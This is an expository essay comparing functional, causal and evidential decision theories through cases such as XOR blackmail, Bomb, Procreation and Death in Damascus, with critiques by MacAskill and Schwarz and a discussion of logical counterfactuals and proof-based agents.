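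Let s be what the agent has observed, and let F(s) be the output of her decision function given s. The rules for CDT and FDT are then:

CDT: value of a after seeing s = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a), s)

FDT: value of a after seeing s = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(F(s) = a))

CDT intervenes on the act, while FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function, which may also affect predictors and copies. CDT also updates the probabilities on the observation s, whereas FDT keeps the agent's prior probabilities and uses s only to select which output she is choosing.

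Suppose an FDT agent sees that both transparent boxes are full. She intervenes on F(full), which the Predictor consulted before filling the second box. If F(full) is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the second box is full and she faces the choice she faces now. If F(full) is "both", there is a 99% chance that the second box is empty, in which case a different output, F(empty), determines what she does. The expected values are therefore the same as before, $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box. She still believes that there is a million dollars in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the situations she imagines as tools for comparing options, not as descriptions of what she believes.

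FDT recommends paying in the other two cases for the same reason. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the output F(heads) determines both whether she pays on heads and whether the predictor rewards her on tails. She uses a 50% chance for each result in her calculation, even after she has seen the coin land.

FDT differs from TDT in two main ways. First, FDT doesn't condition on the observation, so it needs no special instruction to recompute the observations that depend on the agent's choice. This is also why it recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, where recomputing isn't enough. Second, FDT intervenes on the output, as Altair's version of TDT does, whereas TDT as worded in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper conditions on it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false mathematical statements, such as the statement that a function has an output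 it doesn't have. They therefore assume that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on what, and admit that they don't know how she could work one out herself.

The formula above chooses an act for one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as Dai's revised theory does, but they use the simpler one because they think the two differ only in certain problems with several agents.

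### XOR blackmail

EDT also recommends taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a copy, so a defender of FDT needs other cases to show that it improves on EDT. One is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein proposed in 2015. (In logic, "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true.)

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

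- she has no termites and would pay
- she has termites and would not pay

The letter explains all this. For simplicity, let the predictor never be wrong. The letter arrives, and she has to decide whether to pay.

Under EDT, she should. Given that she has received the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. Suppose that one house in ten has them:

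| Policy | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$100,900 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$100,000 |

A policy of paying costs $900 on average and changes when the letter comes, but it does not change how often houses have termites. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no effect on the termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because F(letter) determines whether the predictor sends the letter but does not affect the termites.

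The tickle defence doesn't help the evidentialist here because, given the letter, her act is conclusive evidence about the termites even if she knows all her beliefs and desires. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because even after firmly deciding to pay, she would conclude that refusing would mean she has termites.

An evidentialist might point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they point out that they end up richer than two-boxers, but here it supports the worse policy, because the letter goes to lucky people who pay and unlucky people who refuse. A similar comparison favours taking both transparent boxes, since among people who see a million dollars, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. Reaching FDT's advice in either case requires comparing everyone who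 might have faced the problem, including those who never saw a full box or received a letter. A critic of FDT can ask why an agent who has seen the evidence should still care about that larger group.

### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, CDT's recommendation is unstable because whichever city the agent expects to be in tomorrow, the other looks safer. Soares and Levinstein value her life at $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo at −$1, and assume that Death's prediction is never wrong.

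James Joyce's solution is for her to keep revising her probabilities until the two acts look equally good. If p is the probability that she will stay, this happens when

(1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000 − $1

which gives p = 50.05%. At that point CDT values each act at $499.50, although she knows that she will die whichever she chooses. Joyce permits her to do either. If she picks at random with those probabilities, she pays for a pointless journey almost half the time.

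Under FDT, her decision function determines both where she goes and where Death expects her to go. Staying is therefore worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so she stays. She also stays under EDT.

Indecision costs her only a dollar here, but the error is much more serious in a variant by Ahmed. The journey is now free, and a stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she lets the coin choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving, so buying it is worth $499. Without it she will certainly die. Yet on Joyce's version of CDT, at least one of staying and fleeing always looks worth $500 or more, so she shouldn't buy the coin. Both EDT and FDT recommend buying it.

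Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case in which no standard version can give the answer they want. The agent may also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If Death meets her there, she can speak with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

| Where she goes | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
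|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, both cities are better for her than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she gets $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. EDT and FDT recommend the climb.

This last case may not persuade many causal theorists. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that people who choose a dominated act can fare much better, and can give the same explanation here. The random coin is harder to explain away because it isn't a dominated option, and few people who were certain to die otherwise would refuse to pay a dollar for an even chance of living.

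### Two changes to causal decision theory

MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT as CDT with two changes. First, the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and evaluates it without conditioning on what she has observed. Second, she uses logical instead of physical causation, so that changing her rule also changes it wherever else the same program runs. Their analysis separates the two changes:

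| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| CDT choosing a rule ("updateless CDT") | One box | One box | Defect |
| CDT with logical causation ("updateful FDT") | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT, with both changes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, either change is enough, because the Predictor would have made a different forecast if the agent had followed a different rule or if its program had produced a different output.

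With transparent boxes, only the first change helps, and both parts of it are necessary. If the agent chose a rule but still took the full box as given, she would value "one box if full" at $1,000,000 and "both if full" at $1,001,000, so she would take both. She needs the same change in the hitchhiker problem, which is equivalent, and in counterfactual mugging, where she mustn't condition on the coin's result. She needs neither change to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, because CDT already recommends refusing.

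Cooperating with the twin requires logical causation. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, both players' policies come from the same source code, and each player knows this. Physically changing how the code runs on one machine doesn't affect the other, so an agent who chooses a policy by reasoning about physical causes still defects. The game gives her no observation to ignore, so the updateless part of FDT makes no difference.

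These results depend on the physical details. Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing because the diagram has an arrow from the agent's rule to the Predictor's forecast. If the Predictor had instead studied a second machine running the same code, physically changing the agent's rule wouldn't affect the forecast, and updateless CDT would recommend taking both boxes. If the twin was copied from the agent after she acquired her rule, changing the rule before the copying would change the twin too. Logical causation gives the same answer in all these versions, as long as the computations match.

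### Other causal proposals

Several philosophers had proposed something close to one of these changes before FDT was named. MacDermott and colleagues place David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) and Christopher Meacham's *Binding and its Consequences* (2010) among proposals to select the best policy instead of the best act. Under these proposals, an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act if given the chance. She can then take only one transparent box or pay the driver without having made any commitment.

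Combined with physical causation, this approach gives the same verdicts as updateless CDT. It therefore covers the three cases at the start of this section if the predictor examined the agent herself, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who runs the same code independently. Meacham rules out policies that would contradict an accurate forecast, such as taking one box only when the second is empty, whereas MacDermott and colleagues change what the predictor forecasts.

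Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spohn changes what counts as influenced by the agent's decision. Soares and Levinstein call the result a very non-standard version of CDT and name it as the one possible exception to their claim that CDT rules out climbing Olympus. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT. If the similarity extends to how the agent treats observations, Spohn's theory would recommend taking one box when the second box is opaque and both when the agent can see the million.

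An evidentialist can adopt the first change alone. In "updateless EDT", the agent chooses the policy that would have been the best news before she saw any evidence. This gives the same advice as FDT in all three columns of the table. It also solves XOR blackmail, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites before the letter comes, and it costs $900 on average. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". It needs only probabilities, not a theory of logical causation, and it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

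## Cases in which the best policy requires a known loss

Following FDT in the last section's cases cost the agent $100 or $1,000 when she acted. Many people will accept a loss of that size for a policy that pays well, so critics of FDT have looked for cases in which the loss is much larger and the agent can see before she acts that she will get nothing in return.

### Bomb

The best-known example, Bomb, comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in the left box only if he forecast "right". His forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note saying he forecast "right".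 She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends the left box, for these reasons:

1. If her decision function returns "left" when she sees the bomb, the simulated agent almost certainly took the left box too. The predictor then planted no bomb, and she takes the left box for nothing.
2. If her decision function returns "right", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and planted the bomb, and she pays $100.
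3. Paying nothing is better than paying $100, so her function should return "left".

Suppose that death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Before the predictor makes his forecast, the two policies are worth:

Taking the left box on seeing the bomb: −D × 10⁻²⁴

Taking the right box on seeing the bomb: −$100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴), or almost exactly −$100

The left-box policy is better unless D, the dollar equivalent of dying, is more than about $10²⁶. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, the policy is still better with a much less accurate predictor, as long as he errs less than about once in 100,000 forecasts. Under FDT, an agent who refused to accept any chance of death, however small, to save $100 should pay the $100. Few people have that preference, since most would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to save less than that.

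These figures assume that she has no doubts about the story. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought that an agent who saw the bomb had more probably been misinformed about the predictor. The predictor might, for example, plant bombs for everyone. If she had thought beforehand that the chance of this was more than about 1 in 100,000, and death is as bad as losing $10 million, FDT would also recommend paying. Some of the intuition against the left box may come from doubts of this kind, which are hard to put aside on request. MacAskill's objection still applies to an agent without such doubts.

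Another commenter noticed that the description omits what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the forecast depended on what the agent does when there is no bomb. The real agent's response to a bomb then affects only whether she burns, so FDT recommends the right box. FDT recommends the left box only if the predictor showed the simulated agent the bomb and the note.

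MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Some people would object that nobody should be completely certain of such things, and he answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker to pay the driver once she has reached the city, and forbids leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. Anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay therefore rejects the principle, however undeniable it sounds, and needs some other reason to avoid the left box.

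### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if made public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 for her silence. She is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting how people will respond, and she has no reason to blackmail someone who would refuse. The man is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay.

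FDT can recommend refusing. If the man's decision function returns "refuse", the blackmailer probably foresaw this and left him alone. If it returns "pay", she probably foresaw that too, and he loses a dollar. Let r be her reliability, R the cost of ruin and c the price of her silence. In advance, the policies are worth:

Paying: −r × c

Refusing: −(1 − r) × R

Refusing to pay is better than paying when R/c is less than r/(1 − r), where R is the harm from ruin, c is the payment and r is the probability that the blackmailer's forecast is right. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the blackmailer demands $1, refusing is better only if her forecasts are right more than 99.999% of the time. If they are right 99% of the time, FDT recommends refusing only when ruin is less than 99 times as bad as the payment.

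A reader called James made a similar point in a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post. He accused Schwarz of a major mistake, because FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz answered that a fallible blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. The formula supports both claims. FDT would rarely recommend risking ruin to save a dollar when the blackmailer is human, but Schwarz's argument requires only a possible case in which it does.

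The calculation is the same as in Bomb, with ruin in place of death and $1 in place of $100. Many people admire someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer, but few admire someone who takes the left box. People usually admire the refusal because it discourages other blackmailers or denies a wrongdoer her profit. Neither reason applies in MacAskill's Bomb, where the predictor is dead and the agent is alone. Schwarz removes the first reason from the blackmail case, and many people then lean towards paying.

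### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed.

Under FDT, he supposes that his decision function returns "no children". His father's function would then have returned the same answer, so there is a significant chance that he would not exist. If the function returns "children", he exists and is miserable. Since he prefers a miserable life to none, FDT recommends having children. But he already exists, so having children now would only make him miserable.

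The verdict depends on how sure he is about his father. Let a happy life be worth 10, a miserable one 4 and non-existence 0. (The numbers are illustrative and not Schwarz's.) Let s be the probability that his father followed FDT in the same situation, and suppose that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. Then

Having children: 4

Not having children: (1 − s) × 10

FDT recommends having children when s is above 60%.

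A similar case with money grew out of a reader's comment under the post. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. Before paying him, she had read the FDT paper and worked out that, under FDT, he should return the $9. This amused her, so she gave him $20. If she had found that FDT recommends keeping the money, she would have given him only $10. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10 and returns the $9, while a CDT agent keeps all $20.

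The predictor in Bomb examined the agent herself, but Alice never examined Fred, and the father chose before his son existed. Alice's generosity depended on what the *theory* recommends rather than what Fred is like, so an engineer designing an agent to do well in Fred's position would build one that kept the money. Schwarz objects that an agent following FDT considers more than the consequences of her own disposition, because she supposes that FDT in general gives a certain answer.

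### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

A critic can accept that the disposition to take the left box is worth having and still deny that taking it is rational. Derek Parfit called this combination "rational irrationality" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In an example he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though being in that state benefits him.

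MacAskill thinks the label is inaccurate because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He would assess acts, dispositions and kinds of people separately, each by its expected causal effects. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares are really asking which decision procedure is best to have, a question that CDT and EDT, as theories of right action, were not meant to answer.

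Schwarz makes a related argument against the claim that FDT agents do better. As in XOR blackmail, they do better only if the comparison includes everyone who might have received the demand, not just those who did. That comparison measures how well a *type* of agent does, which depends partly on how others treat that type. Schwarz doesn't think this shows whether a given act is rational. He prefers to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, though he admits he can't prove this is the better test.

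He also argues that the wider comparison may not favour one-boxers. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon finds out what people would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for those who would take both boxes there, and nothing for those who would take one. A transparent box again holds $1,000. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, FDT agents included. With a perfect predictor and a perfect demon, the winnings are:

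| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

Someone who expected to face each problem once would do $1,000 better as a two-boxer. A defender can say that Newcomb's Revenge is not decision-determined, because the prize depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original. A commenter replied that real life resembles Newcomb's problem far more than its reverse, since people often reward those they judge trustworthy. This is plausible, but it means that the disposition's value depends on what the world is like, as Schwarz claims.

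The best plan and the best act can differ even if one values both by CDT. In Schwarz's case "Middle Knowledge", you choose between two doors. Behind the left door is a box holding $7. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, of which you may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in the one she thinks you would take and nothing in the other. Suppose she is reliable, and you have no idea which box you would take. Under CDT, a plan to go right and take the black box is worth $5, as is a plan to go right and take the white one, because the money is equally likely to be in either. The best plan is therefore to go left. But the act of going right is worth nearly $10, because you would then probably take the box she predicted. FDT avoids this conflict because it treats her forecast as depending on the plan, and so values a plan to go right and take the black box at nearly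 $10. Choosing the best plan therefore helps only if one uses the right method to value plans.

#### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of refusing blackmail in a different way, by giving a causal agent enough pride that he would rather expose the blackmailer than pay her, whatever the consequences for him. CDT then recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz would build an agent this way for a world like ours, and he thinks evolution may have done something similar.

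James objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. A decision theory should find the best strategy for given goals, and an agent who values revenge has different goals. The objection is fair if the question is what the original man should do. But Schwarz was explaining how successful agents could come to refuse blackmail, so he can change their goals.

The two sides also disagree about what a decision theory is for. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) looks for the theory that brings an agent the most utility over its lifetime, and argues that AI alignment needs such a theory even if it sometimes recommends strange acts. The Substack essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) replies that how to program an AI is an interesting but separate question. If so, a designer could have good reason to build an agent that takes the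 left box, and MacAskill could still be right that taking it is irrational.

### Does it matter that the loss is rare?

The most common reply to Bomb is that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, such an agent keeps both her life and her $100. This is correct, and it explains why the policy's expected loss is small. But in other cases with the same structure, the loss is not rare.

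*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives an example. Everyone in the world is put to sleep, and a predictor simulates each person to see whether they would cut off a leg thirty years after waking, when doing so would bring them no benefit. He wakes only those he predicts would do it, and his predictions are 99.9% accurate. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cutting off the leg if being awake is worth slightly more than the leg. Nearly everyone who follows this policy wakes up and later has to cut off a leg.

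| Case | Loss that FDT recommends | How often someone with the policy bears it | What settled the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Her life | Once in a trillion trillion times | A simulation of her |
| Blackmail, with forecasts 99.9999% accurate | Ruin | Once in a million times | A forecast about him |
| The leg | A leg | 99.9% of the time | A simulation of the sleeper |
| Procreation | A happy life | Whenever he exists | His father's use of FDT |
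| Alice and Fred | $9 | Every time Alice asks | What FDT recommends |

So rarity can't justify FDT's advice in general. The leg case is the hitchhiker problem with a leg in place of the $1,000. Someone who would pay the driver can hardly object to the structure, but the larger loss may make it harder for them to ignore that the rescue has already happened.

### Judging from before the bomb

A better reply is that the critic judges the policy by its one bad result. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, argued in a comment on MacAskill's post that taking the left box is best given the problem's probabilities. He likened complaining about the bomb to complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it lost. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared the critic to someone who calls passengers fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

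The gambler and the passengers have no choice left once they know the outcome, but the agent in Bomb does. She is more like a passenger who knows that the plane is going down and can buy a parachute for $100. Nobody thinks he should refuse it just because the flight was a good risk when he boarded. A defender will answer that buying a parachute doesn't make crashes more likely, whereas being someone who takes the right box does make bombs more likely. This difference matters only if the agent should still care about bombs she might have faced, which the critic denies.

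MacAskill objects that judging acts by prior probabilities leads to absurd choices. An agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches would have to choose avocado even after tasting both and learning that she prefers hummus. Demski convincingly replies that, as with Dai's urn of coloured balls, the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever sandwich she learns she prefers. Following the best policy conflicts with ordinary updating only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens in other cases.

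Vaniver also described a bet, much like counterfactual mugging, in which people who follow Guaranteed Payoffs do worse than people who would pay. A predictor offers $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, and nobody can enforce payment. If you win, the predictor will pay only if it expects that you would have paid after losing. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. But Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar once you have lost, so a good predictor will never pay you. MacAskill can accept that the disposition to pay is another one worth having, and recommend binding yourself to pay if you can.

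Demski adds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it. The error rate in Bomb implies other runs in which the left box was empty, so he thinks it is legitimate to count them. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a theory by how well its followers do in possible worlds they are not in. Each side's test favours its own theory, and neither side gives the other a reason to change tests. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right *given* subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. But MacAskill could accept the dependence and still deny that it is a reason to take the left box when the bomb is in it.

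### Could the agent be imaginary?

Some defenders deny that the loss is certain. The LessWrong user dxu argued that the man in Schwarz's blackmail case might be a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is only imagining, and that his decision determines which he is. If he refuses, dxu reasoned, the blackmailer probably never made the demand. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one person called the scene in Bomb mostly a figment of the predictor's imagination, and another answered that whatever is happening to him is real.

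Taken literally, the idea works best when the predictor runs a detailed simulation, because the agent may then not know whether she is in it. Suppose she treats each run of her mind as equally likely to be hers, and cares about the real agent as much as about herself. If she is sure she will take the left box, she should think she is almost certainly the simulation, since the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb. Even CDT then recommends the left box, because the simulation's choice causes the prediction.

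But if she is sure that she will take the right box, both the simulated agent and the real one see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being either. Under CDT, an even chance of saving someone else $100 does not justify an even chance of burning to death. So the possibility of being simulated makes the left box acceptable only to a causal agent who already expects to take it.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes two further objections. The first is that if we stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, a conscious agent knows she isn't in it. The second is that a selfish agent in the simulation would have no reason to save the real agent $100. A commenter under MacAskill's post conceded that the second objection applies to updateless decision theory. That theory ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it can't represent this kind of selfishness,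 which people plausibly have.

### Why Procreation needs a different defence

Procreation involves no simulation, and the loss is not rare. Appealing to the other branches is also less persuasive than in Bomb, where the agent would have chosen the left-box policy for herself before the forecast. The son could not have chosen a policy before his father decided, and any commitment after his birth would have come too late to help him.

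Defenders have instead attacked the case itself. In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case offers different payoffs to different agents, since a CDT agent chooses between a happy life and a miserable one, while an FDT agent chooses between a miserable life and none. TDT's supporters gave the same defence for the problem in which a Predictor simulates only TDT agents, and it has the same weakness here. A causal theorist would reply that both sons already exist and both could be happy.

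A defender of FDT could make the comparison more even by having each father follow the same theory as his son. Causal fathers would then tend to have no children, and FDT families would survive in misery. But this differs from Schwarz's case, in which the causal son benefits from a father who followed FDT and does better than a son who also follows FDT.

James argued that the story contradicts itself. The son has children because his existence depends on the answer, but the father had no such reason unless the grandfather had also followed FDT. The chain must start somewhere, and the first man in it would have had no children. Schwarz answered that the son only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle such a belief without paradox. James's argument also assumes that the first man can tell that he is the first. If every man in the family has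 the same evidence about his father, their decision functions receive the same input, and FDT gives them all the same answer.

Bomb and Procreation test different parts of FDT. A causal theorist who chose a policy before seeing any evidence would take the left box, because her policy affected what the predictor found when he examined her. She would not have children in Procreation, because her policy has no physical effect on her father. To reach FDT's answer there, she must also treat her choice as determining what the same function returned in her father's head a generation earlier. Someone who accepts the left box because it is the best policy can therefore still reject FDT's advice in Procreation.

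### Which cases affect TDT

TDT as first stated has the agent update on what she observes, so whether it shares these problems depends on the recomputing step that Yudkowsky added in 2009. Without that step, an agent who sees the bomb takes it as given and pays $100. She also pays the blackmailer, keeps her leg, keeps Alice's $20, and has no children in Procreation. But she doesn't pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem.

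With the recomputing step, the agent asks what she would have observed if her computation had returned a different output. The bomb, the blackmailer's demand, her waking and Alice's generosity all depend on that output, and so does her existence if her father ran the same computation. TDT then recommends the same action as FDT in all these cases. The step that gets the hitchhiker out of the desert also leads the agent in Bomb to take the left box. Vaniver's coin bet is an exception, as counterfactual mugging was, because TDT recommends that she keep her dollar after losing, with or without the step.

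## What would follow if a computation gave a different answer

FDT recommends the left box in Bomb because of what would have happened if the agent's decision function had returned "left". But a function has only one output for a given input, so if it actually returns "right", supposing that it returned "left" means supposing something as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. TDT and FDT need such a supposition for every option the agent doesn't take. The critics in the last section mostly accepted that these suppositions have definite consequences and objected to the resulting advice. A more basic objection is that nobody has explained how to work out the consequences.

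A *logical counterfactual* is a statement about what would be true if a computation had a different output. Philosophers use the wider term *counterpossible* for any statement about what would follow from something impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from cryptography in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The codes that protect Internet traffic rely on certain problems being hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though solutions are easy to check. If P were equal to NP, the codes would fail, and that statement would still seem true after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP. So people can reason about impossible things, but a decision theory needs a rule that works in every case.

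### Why probability and logic do not settle it

Yudkowsky's 2010 version of TDT uses ordinary conditional probability, which is undefined when the agent is certain that its computation returns something else. If the agent is slightly uncertain about itself, the probability is defined but can be misleading. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will almost certainly take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best option, it is probably damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so conditioning makes the best option look bad. The agent needs to know what would follow from taking the option, but the conditional probability reflects what might have led it to do so.

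Classical logic has the opposite problem. It allows too much to follow, because a contradiction implies every statement (the *principle of explosion*). In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz compares FDT's suppositions to a proof that there is no largest prime, in which a mathematician supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows until she reaches a contradiction. Suppose that FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. By the mathematician's standard, if it had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars, and any other claim about its contents would have been true as well.

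In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he thinks such a world would have radically different laws and perhaps no atoms. If an agent had to imagine a world like that for every option she rejects, she would find nothing of value in any of those worlds.

A defender of FDT wants a more limited change, in which the function returns something different and the rest of arithmetic stays the same. Schwarz doubts that this is coherent. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply the function's real output. If she supposes a different output, her probabilities break the rule that she must be certain of whatever follows from what she is certain of. It is also unclear how far the change extends. The function may return one act in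 one problem and a different act in another. If supposing a different answer to the first problem also changes the answer to the second, FDT may recommend an act in the first because of the advantages of doing something else in the second.

### Graphs with logical nodes

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make these suppositions precise. One extends the earlier diagram of the two calculators. The agent sets the node for its own algorithm to each option in turn, as in Altair's version of TDT.

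This works if someone has already drawn the right diagram. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might run the agent's algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code, and the agent would have to recognise it. Finding every exact copy would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram would then need a node that depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

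The agent also needs a rule for how a change in one logical node affects the others. If another program contains the instruction "run the agent's algorithm and copy the result", changing the algorithm's result clearly changes that program's result too. But another player might choose by consulting a rough model of the agent that never refers to the agent's algorithm. The two players' choices are then correlated, but Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of whether changing one would change the other.

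Different diagrams of the same story can lead to different advice. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case in which pressing a button kills all psychopaths. The agent wants a world without psychopaths, but she also very much wants to live, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. They think the most natural diagram makes psychopathy depend on her decision function, because being a psychopath consists in what one would do in various circumstances. On that diagram, if her function returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she should not press the button. In another diagram they mention, psychopathy is a prior condition that partly controls what people do.

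Suppose, for illustration, that she values a world without psychopaths at 10 and death at −100, and that her initial probability of being a psychopath is 5%. If her output can't affect whether she is a psychopath, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so she should press. FDT yields no recommendation until someone chooses between the diagrams.

### Searching for proofs

The other attempt uses no diagram. It treats the whole situation as a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A, and computes the outcome. E therefore includes everything that depends on A's output, including the behaviour of copies. The agent can look for mathematical proofs of what E returns if A returns a given act.

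The procedure lists the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks for each available act whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A returns this act, then E returns this outcome". It returns the first act with such a proof. If no act has one, it returns the act that comes first alphabetically.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with the payoffs used earlier, the highest payoff is 5. Neither act provably leads to it, because the copy always matches the agent. The next highest is 3, and cooperating provably leads to it, so the procedure returns "cooperate". The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is or how to recognise it, because the proof itself shows that the copy's act matches the agent's.

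The procedure requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice rather than write a usable program. A more serious limitation is that the procedure needs a proof of a particular outcome, which may not exist if the outcome depends on chance. The axioms may also be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

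Being able to prove what the other player will do can be a disadvantage. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any larger number would leave it with nothing, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

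The principle of explosion also causes problems when one program uses the procedure to find the best option for another. Suppose the other program can choose High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but consists of a single instruction to return Low. Peano arithmetic proves that it does not return Medium, and therefore proves that if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it reports that Medium is best. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether there is any sensible answer to what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

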